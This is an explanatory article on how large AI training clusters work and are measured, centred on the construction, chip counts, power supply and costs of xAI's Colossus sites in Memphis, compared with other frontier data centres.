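# Large GPU training clusters such as xAI's Colossus: how they are built, who builds them, and why it matters who has one

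## What a training cluster is and how its size is measured

A training cluster is a large group of AI chips connected by a fast network so they can train one model together. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia first sold for video games. They are also very good at matrix multiplications, which make up nearly all of the computation in training. Google and Amazon design their own rival chips, and "accelerator" is the general term for all of these chips. The best-known cluster is probably Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in 122 days in 2024 with about 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

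A single chip has too little memory to train a large language model, and it would also take far too long. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest version of Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, more than ten H100s can hold, and training has to store a good deal more. Time is the harder limit. A single H100 would need about 24,000 years to do the arithmetic that a Meta cluster of 98,304 H100s could do in 90 days.

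### The training step

Training repeats one short cycle hundreds of thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of training data and predicts, at each point in a text, the next token (a word or a piece of one). The gap between the predictions and the real text gives an error score, the loss. The backward pass then goes through the model's layers in reverse and calculates the gradient, which is, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Where several copies of the model have worked on different data, they now add up their gradients. Last comes the weight update ("weights" and "parameters" mean nearly the same thing), in which a program called the optimizer moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the update is:

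*new weights = old weights − learning rate × (sum of the copies' gradients ÷ number of copies)*

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Optimizers used in practice also keep running averages of past gradients for every weight, which is a large part of why training needs much more memory than storing the weights alone.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a step took about 20 seconds on Meta's cluster. At that rate, a 90-day run would contain almost 390,000 steps. Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that every GPU has to finish a step before any can begin the next, so one slow chip holds up all the others.

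### Splitting the work

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Each copy of the model, or replica, computes gradients on its own share of the batch. An operation called all-reduce then adds up the gradients and gives every replica the total. All-reduce is a collective, meaning a communication operation that involves many GPUs. The gradient for a batch is the sum of the gradients for its parts, so the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one machine had processed the whole batch. Meta's test used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each, spread over four buildings.

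Each replica needed thousands of GPUs because together they had to hold and process a model with several trillion parameters. Engineers split the model in several ways at once. Pipeline parallelism splits it by layer. One set of GPUs holds the first layers and passes its results to the set that holds the next ones, and the batch goes through in small pieces so that the later sets are not idle for long. Tensor parallelism splits each layer. A layer is mostly a multiplication by a large matrix, so each GPU can hold some of the matrix's columns and compute part of the result, and the group then combines the parts. Salpekar and colleagues also divided long inputs between GPUs (context parallelism) and had each GPU store only a slice of the weights, fetching the rest from other GPUs as needed (fully sharded data parallelism). If a model consists partly of separate "experts", only a few of which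 process any one token, engineers can also place different experts on different GPUs.

The methods differ greatly in how often the GPUs must exchange data. Tensor parallelism requires an exchange inside every layer, while replicas combine their gradients only once per step. Meta's engineers therefore kept each replica within a single building and let only the gradient exchange cross between buildings, where delays are longer. They settled on 10 to 20 replicas. Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the capacity lost when one breaks down, but each would have to fit the complete training state into fewer chips.

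### From chip to campus

*Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024) describes the first Colossus layout from a tour of the building. Supermicro, which made the servers shown, sponsored the article, but that seems unlikely to have distorted the rack count. Each server holds eight H100s, and eight servers make a rack of 64 GPUs, with a unit at the bottom that pumps coolant through them. Eight racks form a group of 512 GPUs with its own networking, and these groups fill four halls of about 25,000 GPUs each. At that density, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 servers and more than 1,500 racks, and xAI also had to find room for storage, ordinary processors and network switches.

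A newer Nvidia rack, the GB300 NVL72, holds 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 72 GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. All 72 GPUs share Nvidia's fastest link, NVLink, with a combined bandwidth of 130 terabytes a second, whereas in H100 servers only the eight GPUs in one box share it. A group of GPUs that splits single layers between them can therefore be nine times as large without relying on slower links. The new rack also has more memory. Nvidia lists 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory for the closely related GB200 rack, enough for 16 copies of the largest Llama 3 model's weights, while a server of eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, too little for one copy.

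Terms for anything larger than a single hall are less precise. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of computing for AI, counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them.

### How much arithmetic a cluster can do

The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The total for a training run is a product of four quantities:

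*training compute = number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s per GPU × utilisation × time*

The peak is the chip's speed under ideal conditions, and utilisation is the share of that peak used for useful training arithmetic. The rest of the time, the chip is mostly waiting for data from its memory, partial results from other GPUs, or the previous stage of the pipeline.

Nvidia's data sheet lists a peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic (one teraFLOP is 10¹² operations), with an asterisk because the figure assumes sparsity. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a fixed pattern, and frontier training runs generally don't use it. The peak without it, called the dense peak, is half as high, or about 989 teraFLOP/s, according to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a hardware guide from a university computing service. Meta measured about 450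 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 45% of the dense peak.

A utilisation figure means little unless the reader knows which peak it is measured against, and the number format matters as much as the asterisk. The H100's dense peak in 8-bit arithmetic is twice its 16-bit peak, so the same 450 teraFLOP/s would be only 23% utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak.

With Meta's numbers, in which the 450 already has the utilisation built in, the formula gives:

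*98,304 GPUs × 450 × 10¹² FLOP/s ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s*

*4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s × 7,776,000 seconds (90 days) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP*

The 90 days are an assumption. Meta measured this speed in one short experiment, and a real 90-day run would lose time to hardware failures, so 3.4 × 10²⁶ is the most this cluster could deliver in that time at the measured speed.

Because the formula is a product, a cluster with fewer chips can reach the same total by running longer. The 16,000 GPUs that trained Llama 3, running at the same 450 teraFLOP/s, would need about a year and a half. That is a long wait in this industry, because by Epoch AI's count the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus opened.

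### Chips, H100-equivalents and megawatts

A chip count is a good measure of a cluster's size only if the chips are alike. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines a site's size in H100-equivalents as the combined peak dense 8-bit performance of all its chips, divided by that of one H100, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A GB200 rack peaks at 360 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 5 × 10¹⁵ for each of its 72 GPUs, so one Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of xAI's second Memphis site, counts the first 110,000 Blackwell GPUs there as 278,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 chips each count as less than one H100. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) counts nearly 500,000 of them in Indiana as 300,000 H100-equivalents.

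H100-equivalents compare only peak computing speed, so two sites of equal size by this measure can differ in memory, network quality and the utilisation their engineers achieve.

Builders and electricity companies tend to measure clusters in megawatts, but the figure for one set of chips depends on which equipment is counted. In a filing to investors, SpaceX, which xAI joined in February 2026, stated about 210 megawatts of "compute power" for those first 110,000 GPUs. Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the GPU servers. Adding 14% for the remaining computing equipment gives 239 megawatts of IT power, the measure in Epoch AI's rankings. For operators other than the big cloud companies, Epoch AI assumes by default that cooling and other overheads add another 40% at peak, which would put the whole facility at about 335 megawatts. All three figures are capacities, and average consumption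 is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because equipment sits idle or needs maintenance.

Salpekar and colleagues give the GPU count for Llama 3, and the other rows come from Epoch AI. xAI took the name SpaceXAI after it joined SpaceX.

| Date | Run or site | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents | IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Llama 3 training run | Meta | 16,000 | – |
| September 2024 | Colossus, Memphis | xAI | 100,000 | – |
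| February 2025 | Colossus, enlarged | xAI | 200,000 | – |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |
| | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 |
| | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 |
| | Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 |
| | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 |

Clusters of 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs were at the frontier in 2024 and 2025, but newer ones are much larger. New Carlisle overtook Colossus in June 2025 with 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Colossus 2 now has about seven times the capacity Colossus had in February 2025. The record for power doubles every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

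The ranking of clusters depends on the measure. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity. It also has far more chips, roughly 1.3 million if they are all Trainium2s, as Epoch AI estimates. Abilene has about 400,000 chips, all Nvidia B200 and B300 GPUs according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), and Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) counts 302,400 of them as B300s. At the start of November, New Carlisle led Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with Colossus 2 second at 946 megawatts, although Colossus 2 already had the most computing capacity. Colossus 2 has since taken the lead in power too. Small gaps between clusters are not meaningful, because Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80% of the time. Prometheus and Fairwater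 Atlanta, for example, are a thousand H100-equivalents apart, which is too close to establish which is larger.

None of these measures shows whether all the chips at a site can work on one job. The network between buildings may be too slow, or the owner may rent parts of the site to different customers. Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor both use Colossus 2 alongside its owner. If the whole site worked on a single run for 90 days at Meta's 45% utilisation, it would perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fifteen times the figure for Meta's cluster, but with three companies sharing the chips, no one run is likely to get that much. Companies have also linked several campuses into one cluster for a single training run, though Epoch AI describes this as uncommon and, to date, below frontier scale. The published GPU counts for individual runs are much smaller than the totals for the largest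 sites. In January 2026, Salpekar and colleagues put the models that followed Llama 3 at 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs.

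## How Colossus was built and enlarged

Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after OpenAI and Google had begun training large language models, and its early clusters were small. *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus* (Hetzner, 2024) reported that xAI used about 15,000 H100s for its Grok 2 model. *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’* (Buntz, 2025) gave the number as 8,000, based on a company livestream. For Grok 3, Musk wanted 100,000 GPUs in one place. By xAI's account, suppliers quoted 18 to 24 months for a new data centre, so the company looked for an empty building.

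### The factory in Memphis

xAI considered seven or eight other sites before it settled on a former Electrolux appliance factory in South Memphis. Musk took about a week to make the final decision, in March 2024. Electrolux had opened the plant in 2012 and closed it in 2020, and a property company had bought it in December 2023 for $35 million. It has 785,000 square feet of floor space, or about 73,000 square metres. The price was trivial beside the cluster itself. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a dated profile of the site, puts the cost of the first 100,000 GPUs and their facility at $5.3 billion.

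Besides a building that xAI could start filling at once, the site had spare land and a nearby wastewater plant that could supply cooling water. It did not have enough electricity. The original connection was 15 megawatts according to Buntz and 8 according to other accounts, while Epoch AI estimates that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment need about 139 megawatts.

The company chose the site before it announced the project in June 2024, although Hetzner dates the choice to that month. Many residents and city council members learned of the plan on the day of the announcement or the day before.

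### What has to be ready before training can start

In project planning, the critical path is the longest chain of tasks in which each has to wait for the one before. A day saved on that chain brings the opening a day closer, while a day saved elsewhere changes nothing. For a cluster like Colossus, the following have to be in place before a full-scale run can begin:

- a finished building with room for the racks;
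- electricity, from a substation or from generators, with cables to every rack;
- cooling, which at Colossus means large water pipes, a pump unit in each rack, and chillers outside that cool the water for its next trip;
- the 12,500 GPU servers, plus storage and ordinary processors;
- the network, for which Kennedy counted nine fast links per GPU server, or about 112,500 in all, with workers cutting each fibre run to length and labelling it;
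- matching firmware and tested connections, so that the servers can work as one machine.

A developer usually secures land and a grid connection, clears the ground, puts up the building and then fits it out, largely in that order. In its comparison of construction speeds, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, to allow for interior work, racks and networking. That is longer than the 122 days xAI reports for the whole of Colossus. Starting with an existing shell therefore explains only part of the speed, and xAI must also have shortened the work that normally comes after the roof.

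It did so partly by overlapping tasks. When Kennedy visited during construction, crews were still hauling large power cables into place while racks were starting up. Epoch AI estimates that 25,000 GPUs, the capacity of one of the building's four halls, were running on 11 August 2024. xAI most likely switched on the first hall while still fitting out the others.

To avoid waiting for the slowest parts of the project, xAI leased generators and, by its own account, a quarter of all the mobile cooling capacity in the United States. The utility's 150-megawatt connection came only in November 2024, so without the generators the full cluster would have been delayed by at least two months.

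Shortages of money and chips were the other usual causes of delay. xAI raised $6 billion from investors in May 2024, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of what the entire first stage cost, so it could order equipment before the building was ready, without first securing a loan or signing a customer. Nvidia's chips were scarce that year, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon were competing for them. According to Hetzner, xAI got a head start by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company.

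Debugging was harder to speed up, because many faults appear only once the machines are connected. xAI's engineers found servers with mismatched versions of the BIOS (the firmware that starts a computer) and tangled network cables. They unplugged cables to test whether the system stayed stable and rerouted them as needed. Musk recalled working on a BIOS mismatch at 4:20 in the morning.

### What the 122 days cover

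The figure comes from a post by Musk on 2 September 2024. He wrote that the team had brought the "100k H100 training cluster online" that weekend and that it had taken 122 days "from start to finish". He did not say what counted as the start, but 122 days before that weekend was the beginning of May. Epoch AI dates the start of construction, with a new road on the site, to 24 April, 131 days before the post.

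The evidence better supports counting the 122 days from May to September 2024, because Musk tied the figure to the full 100,000 GPUs and the implied start is close to the first visible work. This count leaves out the search for a site, the decision and about a week of groundwork. The figure could also describe the time from decision to first training, since other accounts have Colossus operating in July, and 122 days before that is March, when Musk chose the site.

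Both end dates can be right, because xAI could begin training on part of the cluster in July and finish installing the rest by September. The often-repeated "19 days" is the companies' figure for the time between the first rack's arrival and the start of training. Some press accounts describe it instead as the time needed to install all 100,000 GPUs, or as the time from the first idea to the start of construction, but neither description fits the record. If Epoch AI's estimates for August and September are right, xAI brought 75,000 GPUs online in 22 days, or more than 50 racks a day, well after training had begun. Some of those racks may have been installed earlier but not yet had power.

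The table separates the dates by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Date | GPUs at Colossus 1 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | None, first site work | Epoch AI's construction record |
| July 2024 | First training, number unclear | Company account |
| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 "online" | Musk's post |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 installed, more than 150,000 in one job | Company statements |
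| 22 July 2025 | 230,000 | Musk's breakdown by chip type |

The count for September 2024 is a company claim with some outside support. Kennedy later walked through the four halls and could not open a server because they were all running training jobs. But a supplier sponsored his visit and Musk approved it, and a visitor cannot count 100,000 chips or see whether they are training the same model. xAI published the first figure for GPUs working together in February 2025, when it reported jobs on more than 150,000, three-quarters of those it had installed.

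xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days. If those days followed directly on the first stage, they ended in early December 2024, when Memphis's chamber of commerce did announce a doubling. Epoch AI credits the site with 200,000 only from 17 February 2025, or 168 days after Musk's post. February is the latest plausible date, because it is simply the day on which xAI described the enlarged cluster in public. The 92 days may well be accurate for installation, but the evidence that the larger cluster was in use comes more than two months later. Buntz describes all 200,000 as H100s. Epoch AI's breakdown is 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, a version with more memory, which matches the plan in Musk's September post. The last 30,000 GPUs, which xAI added in 2025, were Blackwells.

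### Colossus 2: from Whitehaven to Southaven

In March 2025 an xAI affiliate paid almost $80 million for a site with a million square feet of space in Whitehaven, another part of Memphis. Land clearing beside the existing warehouse had begun by 28 February, according to Epoch AI. By 8 September xAI had installed 121 chillers, enough cooling for about 200 megawatts, and by 19 October batteries and gas turbines were in place. Epoch AI uses that October date as the start of the site's first cluster, which has 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips.

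SpaceX gives a much shorter time. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* (2026) cites the company's S-1, the filing a US firm makes before it first sells shares to the public. SpaceX stated there that the first cluster of Colossus 2 took 91 days to bring online, and that the industry typically needs about two years to build a 100-megawatt site on open land. Epoch AI's October date is 233 days after land clearing began. If both that date and the 91-day figure are right, SpaceX started counting around 20 July, nearly five months after work began on the site. The 122 days for Colossus 1 cover almost all of the site work, so the two figures do not show that xAI built the second site faster.

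Some press accounts put the opening later still. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a Russian report based on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, dates it to January 2026. Musk was then speaking of a gigawatt, but satellite images showed cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts. That is close to the 335 megawatts that Epoch AI's estimates imply for the whole facility at the time. The site came close to a gigawatt about five months later, reaching 946 megawatts of IT power by mid-June, again by Epoch AI's estimate.

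The chips arrived in three large blocks. The first was the 110,000 GB200s. The second was 110,000 GB300s, a newer Blackwell version, which Epoch AI dates to about 6 April 2026. The third, another 220,000 GB300s, was running by 15 June. SpaceX disclosed the quantities in its S-1, and Epoch AI matched them to satellite images of the cooling equipment. Its dates are those of the images, so a block may have started some weeks earlier. By these dates, the third block came online about 70 days after the second, and it alone had more than five times the computing capacity of the original Colossus.

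Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Buys Building to Expand ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2025) reported on 30 December that xAI had bought a third building, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, next to the Whitehaven site. Musk named it MACROHARDRR. The Whitehaven warehouse was already called MACROHARD, a joke about Microsoft. Area Development's *xAI Plans Southaven, Mississippi, Data Center Operations* (2026) describes the $20 billion project as another retrofit, with operations due to begin in February 2026. In April, however, Epoch AI found that xAI was only starting to build the cooling array for the site's second building, presumably this one.

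Later additions include new construction as well as conversions.

| Building | Site before | Planned GPUs | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACROHARD, Memphis | Warehouse | 330,000 | First chips about October 2025 |
| MACROHARDRR, Southaven | Existing building | 220,000 | Company target February 2026, cooling unfinished in April |
| MiniHard, near the state line | New building | 220,000 | Roof half finished in June 2026 |
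| Gun Range, Southaven | Police and fire training ground | 420,000 with Spam | Musk's target: end of November 2026 |
| Spam, Southaven | Warehouse for Spam tinned meat | (see Gun Range) | Musk's target: December 2026 |

The planned GPU counts come from ServerNews. Gun Range is to have two single-storey buildings for training, and the converted Spam warehouse is for inference, or running finished models for users.

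MiniHard is the better test of how fast the company can build, because it had no old shell to start from. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) put its construction at about five months and expected Gun Range to take about four. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry, and are openly enthusiastic about Musk's plans. The five months cover only construction, which can end well before all the chips are running. The four months for Gun Range may also be hard to reconcile with Musk's deadline, because they report that no data hall at the new sites had begun to rise by 14 September, and four months from then would end in January.

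### How many Blackwell chips there are

Published counts for Colossus 2 range from 440,000 chips to 1.2 million, mostly because some include planned chips as well as delivered ones. The three blocks in SpaceX's S-1 total 440,000 GPUs, of which 110,000 are GB200s and 330,000 are GB300s. The plans for MACROHARD, MACROHARDRR and MiniHard total 770,000. Gun Range and Spam bring that to 1.19 million, which is evidently the source of Musk's forecast of about 1.2 million by the end of 2026.

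Some totals also include the older site, Colossus 1. Heffernan (2026), in *Musk and Colossus*, reported 670,000 accelerators and 1.29 gigawatts in September, citing Epoch AI. That matches the sum of Colossus 2, with 440,000 accelerators and 946 megawatts of IT power, and Colossus 1, with 230,000 accelerators and 340 megawatts.

The product names cause further confusion because a GB200 or GB300 module contains one ordinary processor and two GPUs. Judging by power consumption, "110,000 GB200s" probably means 110,000 GPUs, not 220,000. Epoch AI's figure of 239 megawatts for the first block works out at about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU if there are 110,000, compared with 1.4 for each H100 at the first Colossus. If there were 220,000, each would need only 1.1 kilowatts, less than an H100, even though each does two and a half times as much arithmetic.

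The split between GB200s and GB300s doesn't affect the estimated computing capacity, because Epoch AI counts each as about 2.5 H100s. Its late-November figure of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents therefore corresponds to roughly 580,000 Blackwell GPUs. xAI planned 550,000 for the first two buildings, so if it kept to those plans, at least a small part of MiniHard was already running. Musk's forecast would require the number of chips to double again in about five weeks.

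### Build times compared with Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is close to Colossus 2 in size, and its developer, Crusoe, also built its own gas plant. The main difference is that Crusoe started from open land. Times in the table run from the first site work and are based on Epoch AI's estimates for all three sites.

| Site | First site work | First large block running | Later milestone |
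|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 24 April 2024 | 35 MW after 109 days | 139 MW after 131 days |
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 239 MW after 233 days | 946 MW after 472 days |
| Stargate Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 103 MW after 483 days | 824 MW after 884 days |

Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts in slightly less time than Abilene took to open its first building. Over the whole period, xAI added about 2 megawatts a day, while Crusoe added about 0.9 at Abilene. xAI was faster at the beginning partly because it used an old warehouse, but the gap did not close after that advantage had passed.

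Crusoe was fast by the standards of new construction. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that two buildings opened 12 months after vertical construction began, the fastest time the research firm has recorded. Epoch AI is more cautious and says the second building was fully running only in December 2025, three months after the first. Crusoe had planned to finish the next two in March 2026, but they were late. Epoch AI estimates that they opened in late May, while Cleanview still listed them as offline in June.

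xAI's lead over Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana is far smaller than the contrast between 122 days and two years suggests. Amazon began the campus at about the same time as Crusoe began Abilene, also with new buildings, and powered it from the public grid. Cleanview dates the campus's first 500 megawatts to June 2025 and its first gigawatt to March 2026. Colossus 2 came close to a gigawatt of IT power three months later, in June 2026, but xAI had also started much later. Amazon needed roughly 18 to 22 months, depending on whether the count begins with land clearing or vertical construction, and xAI needed between 15 and 16. Reusing a building saves the most time on the first block of chips. At a gigawatt, power and cooling equipment become a larger part of the job, and an old warehouse supplies little of either.

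### What the speed cost

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the S-1 put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX later removed the figure. The figure clearly excludes chips, since Epoch AI's estimate with chips is $18.6 billion for 490 megawatts, or about $38 million per megawatt. Cleanview's typical price for a finished building with power, but no chips, is $9 million to $11 million per megawatt, and Crusoe's chief executive gave $19.2 million for a campus with its own gas plant. Cheap old warehouses explain some of SpaceX's advantage. Leasing may explain more, because rent on generators and coolers normally counts as a running cost, not as an investment.

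Temporary equipment must also eventually be replaced, which can take working chips offline. By September 2025, xAI had removed some of the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 and was adding large cooling towers, while a third substation appeared to be unconnected. Epoch AI cut its estimate of the site's usable capacity from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 and did not restore it until November. For about seven weeks, roughly a quarter of the cluster may have lacked adequate cooling or power. At Abilene, faults in power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

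Other permanent works are still to come. iXBT's *Colossus 2 набирает мощность* (2026), a Russian news report on SpaceX's disclosures, lists two new substations, at $35 million and $20 million, and a $360 million wastewater plant. The plant is to treat up to 10 million gallons a day, and SpaceX expects it to reduce the draw on the city's aquifer by about 3.64 billion gallons a year. SpaceX has promised to remove its temporary turbines by July 2027, more than a year and a half after the first chips at Colossus 2 started running.

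Neighbours have had to live with noise and exhaust. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Mississippi regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines at the Southaven plant, more than double the number the company had acknowledged. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of nearby homes, partly to settle noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

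In October 2026 Mississippi's environmental regulator accused a SpaceXAI subsidiary of beginning earthworks at three sites before a state stormwater permit covered them. ServerNews reports that the regulator sought up to $25,000 for each day of violation, about $6.1 million in all. Anthropic alone pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, or about $41 million a day. The whole penalty would equal less than four hours of that income, which gives a builder almost no financial reason to wait for a permit.

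## Electricity supply and cooling

An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a cluster must supply about twice that for each one it runs. The server also contains ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans, and its power supplies lose some energy as heat. Nvidia lists a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for its eight-GPU H100 server, or 1,275 watts per GPU. Network switches and storage bring the total before cooling to roughly 1,390 watts per GPU, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of 139 megawatts for 100,000 GPUs.

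| Part | Watts per GPU | Running total | 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 700 | 700 | 70 MW |
| Rest of the server | 575 | 1,275 | 128 MW |
| Switches, storage, other shared machines | 115 | 1,390 | 139 MW |
| Efficient liquid cooling, ordinary day | about 110 | 1,500 | 150 MW |

The cooling row is the least certain. Epoch AI by default adds 40% for overheads at peak, which would put the same cluster at about 195 megawatts on the hottest day. Planners in Memphis assumed 150 megawatts, which is enough if the servers do not all reach their maximum at once in a heatwave.

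### Why a grid connection takes years

Memphis needs about 3,000 megawatts at its peak, so the first Colossus added around 5% to the city's demand. Before a utility accepts a customer of that size, its engineers model the network at its most heavily loaded hour. They check that no line would overload and that the voltage would stay within limits even if a major line or power station failed. Other large customers are applying at the same time, and each approval changes the results for the next applicant.

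If the model shows a weak point, someone has to strengthen the network before the customer can connect. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and waits of two or three years have been common. A new transmission line needs land and permits along its whole route. If the region is also short of generating capacity, the customer may have to wait for a new power station.

Memphis had little spare power. In December 2022 its utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had to impose rolling blackouts during several days of extreme cold. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposes xAI's turbines, later urged the power supplier to put households ahead of the cluster. Data centres are also raising demand nationwide. Gaffney, in *SpaceXAI’s Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*, cites a projection that their share of US electricity will grow from 4 or 5% now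 to between 9 and 17% by 2030.

### How the Memphis sites got their power

The old factory's 8-megawatt grid connection could power fewer than 6,000 H100s, so the leased generators, which were gas turbines, had to supply the rest. Burning fuel heats compressed air, which expands and spins a shaft, as in a jet engine, and the shaft drives a generator. The turbines were mostly 2.5 or 16 megawatts and burned gas from a 16-inch main.

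The 150-megawatt connection followed in November 2024, about eight months after Musk chose the building, which is quick for a load of this size. That same month, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned company that supplies the region's local utilities, approved more than 100 megawatts for the site. xAI removed some of the turbines, but it was also doubling the number of GPUs, and the new connection was soon too small.

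Aerial images from April 2025 showed 35 turbines at Colossus with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts. One estimate put the enlarged cluster's maximum demand at 250 megawatts, so the turbines could have supplied all of it without the grid. xAI probably wanted the extra capacity to cover breakdowns and power more chips. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 permanent turbines. If these are 16-megawatt models, they add about 240 megawatts to the 150 from the grid, for a total of about 390. Epoch AI puts the site's current IT power at 340 megawatts.

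Colossus 2 depended much more on behind-the-meter power, which is electricity generated for the site's own use without passing through the public grid. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the city utility supplied less than 160 megawatts to the two Memphis campuses combined. Most of the rest came from a plant just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

The number of turbines there was long disputed. In January 2026 xAI acknowledged 27. A lawsuit filed in April alleged at least 27, with a capacity of at least 495 megawatts. That was probably an undercount, because Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment could draw 490 megawatts by then, excluding cooling. In July, emails between regulators and the company's representatives put the number at 59 (Stanciuc, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, 2026). Gaffney gives a combined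 capacity of about 1,775 megawatts for the 69 turbines in the state regulators' count, an average of 26 megawatts each, compared with 18 in the lawsuit.

On 29 November 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA's network at 500 kilovolts, which would provide "almost a gigawatt" more. High voltage suits such a large load because it delivers the same power with less current, and the heat lost in a line rises with the square of the current. TVA publicly welcomed SpaceX, and Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported on 1 December that power was flowing.

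TVA has confirmed the connection but has not said how much power it will supply. The only figure on record from its board is the "more than 100 megawatts" it approved in August, which sets no upper limit. Musk's figure is plausible because a 500-kilovolt line can easily carry a gigawatt, but the campus may not be entitled to draw that much yet.

### On-site gas compared with the grid

The main advantage of on-site gas is speed. Colossus 2 ran for about 13 months before the TVA connection, while its IT power grew from 239 to at least 946 megawatts. Gaffney cites Cleanview's estimate that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. By Epoch AI's dates, the capacity that ran during those months would have earned roughly $6 billion to $8 billion. This assumes SpaceX could have rented out all of it and none of it would have run without the turbines, so the true gain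 was probably smaller.

The price of electricity hardly matters compared with such revenue. One megawatt used continuously for a year is 8,760 megawatt-hours, which would cost $876,000 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. If on-site power cost twice as much, it would add another $876,000 a year, or about one month's revenue from that megawatt.

A private power plant also needs a lot of capital. Crusoe's campus with its own gas plant costs $8 million to $10 million more per megawatt than Cleanview's figure for a typical data centre without chips, though the plant may not explain all of the gap. Connecting to the grid also has upfront costs. According to Voltgrid News, SpaceX has to build the lines and transformers for its TVA connection, and it has offered to pay for $3.6 billion of grid upgrades for a planned site in Arizona. TVA has also introduced a rate increase of about 10% for data centres,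 which it will phase in over three years from October 2026, according to Smoky Mountain News' *TVA welcomes data centers, but at a price* (2026). TVA has not disclosed how it will divide the cost of serving Colossus 2 among its customers.

Over the long run the grid is usually more reliable, because many power stations back each other up. A site that generates its own power has to own or rent its backup. When Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts of IT power in June, Epoch AI's 40% allowance implied a peak demand of about 1,320 megawatts. The turbines counted in July could supply a third more than that. By late November, IT power had reached 1,246 megawatts, which implies a peak demand of about 1,740 megawatts, almost everything those turbines could produce. Cool weather will have kept actual demand lower, but the site was running out of spare capacity when the grid connection arrived.

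Utilities may accept a large customer sooner if it agrees to curtailment, which means reducing its demand when supplies are short. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) reports that the batteries at Colossus 2 could let the campus leave the grid for four hours when TVA asks. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports that a satellite image from July showed 720 Tesla Megapacks there. If they are Tesla's common 3.9-megawatt-hour model, they could supply about 700 megawatts for four hours. In a longer curtailment, SpaceX would still need turbines or would have to slow some of the computing. The batteries can also smooth the rapid power swings of training.

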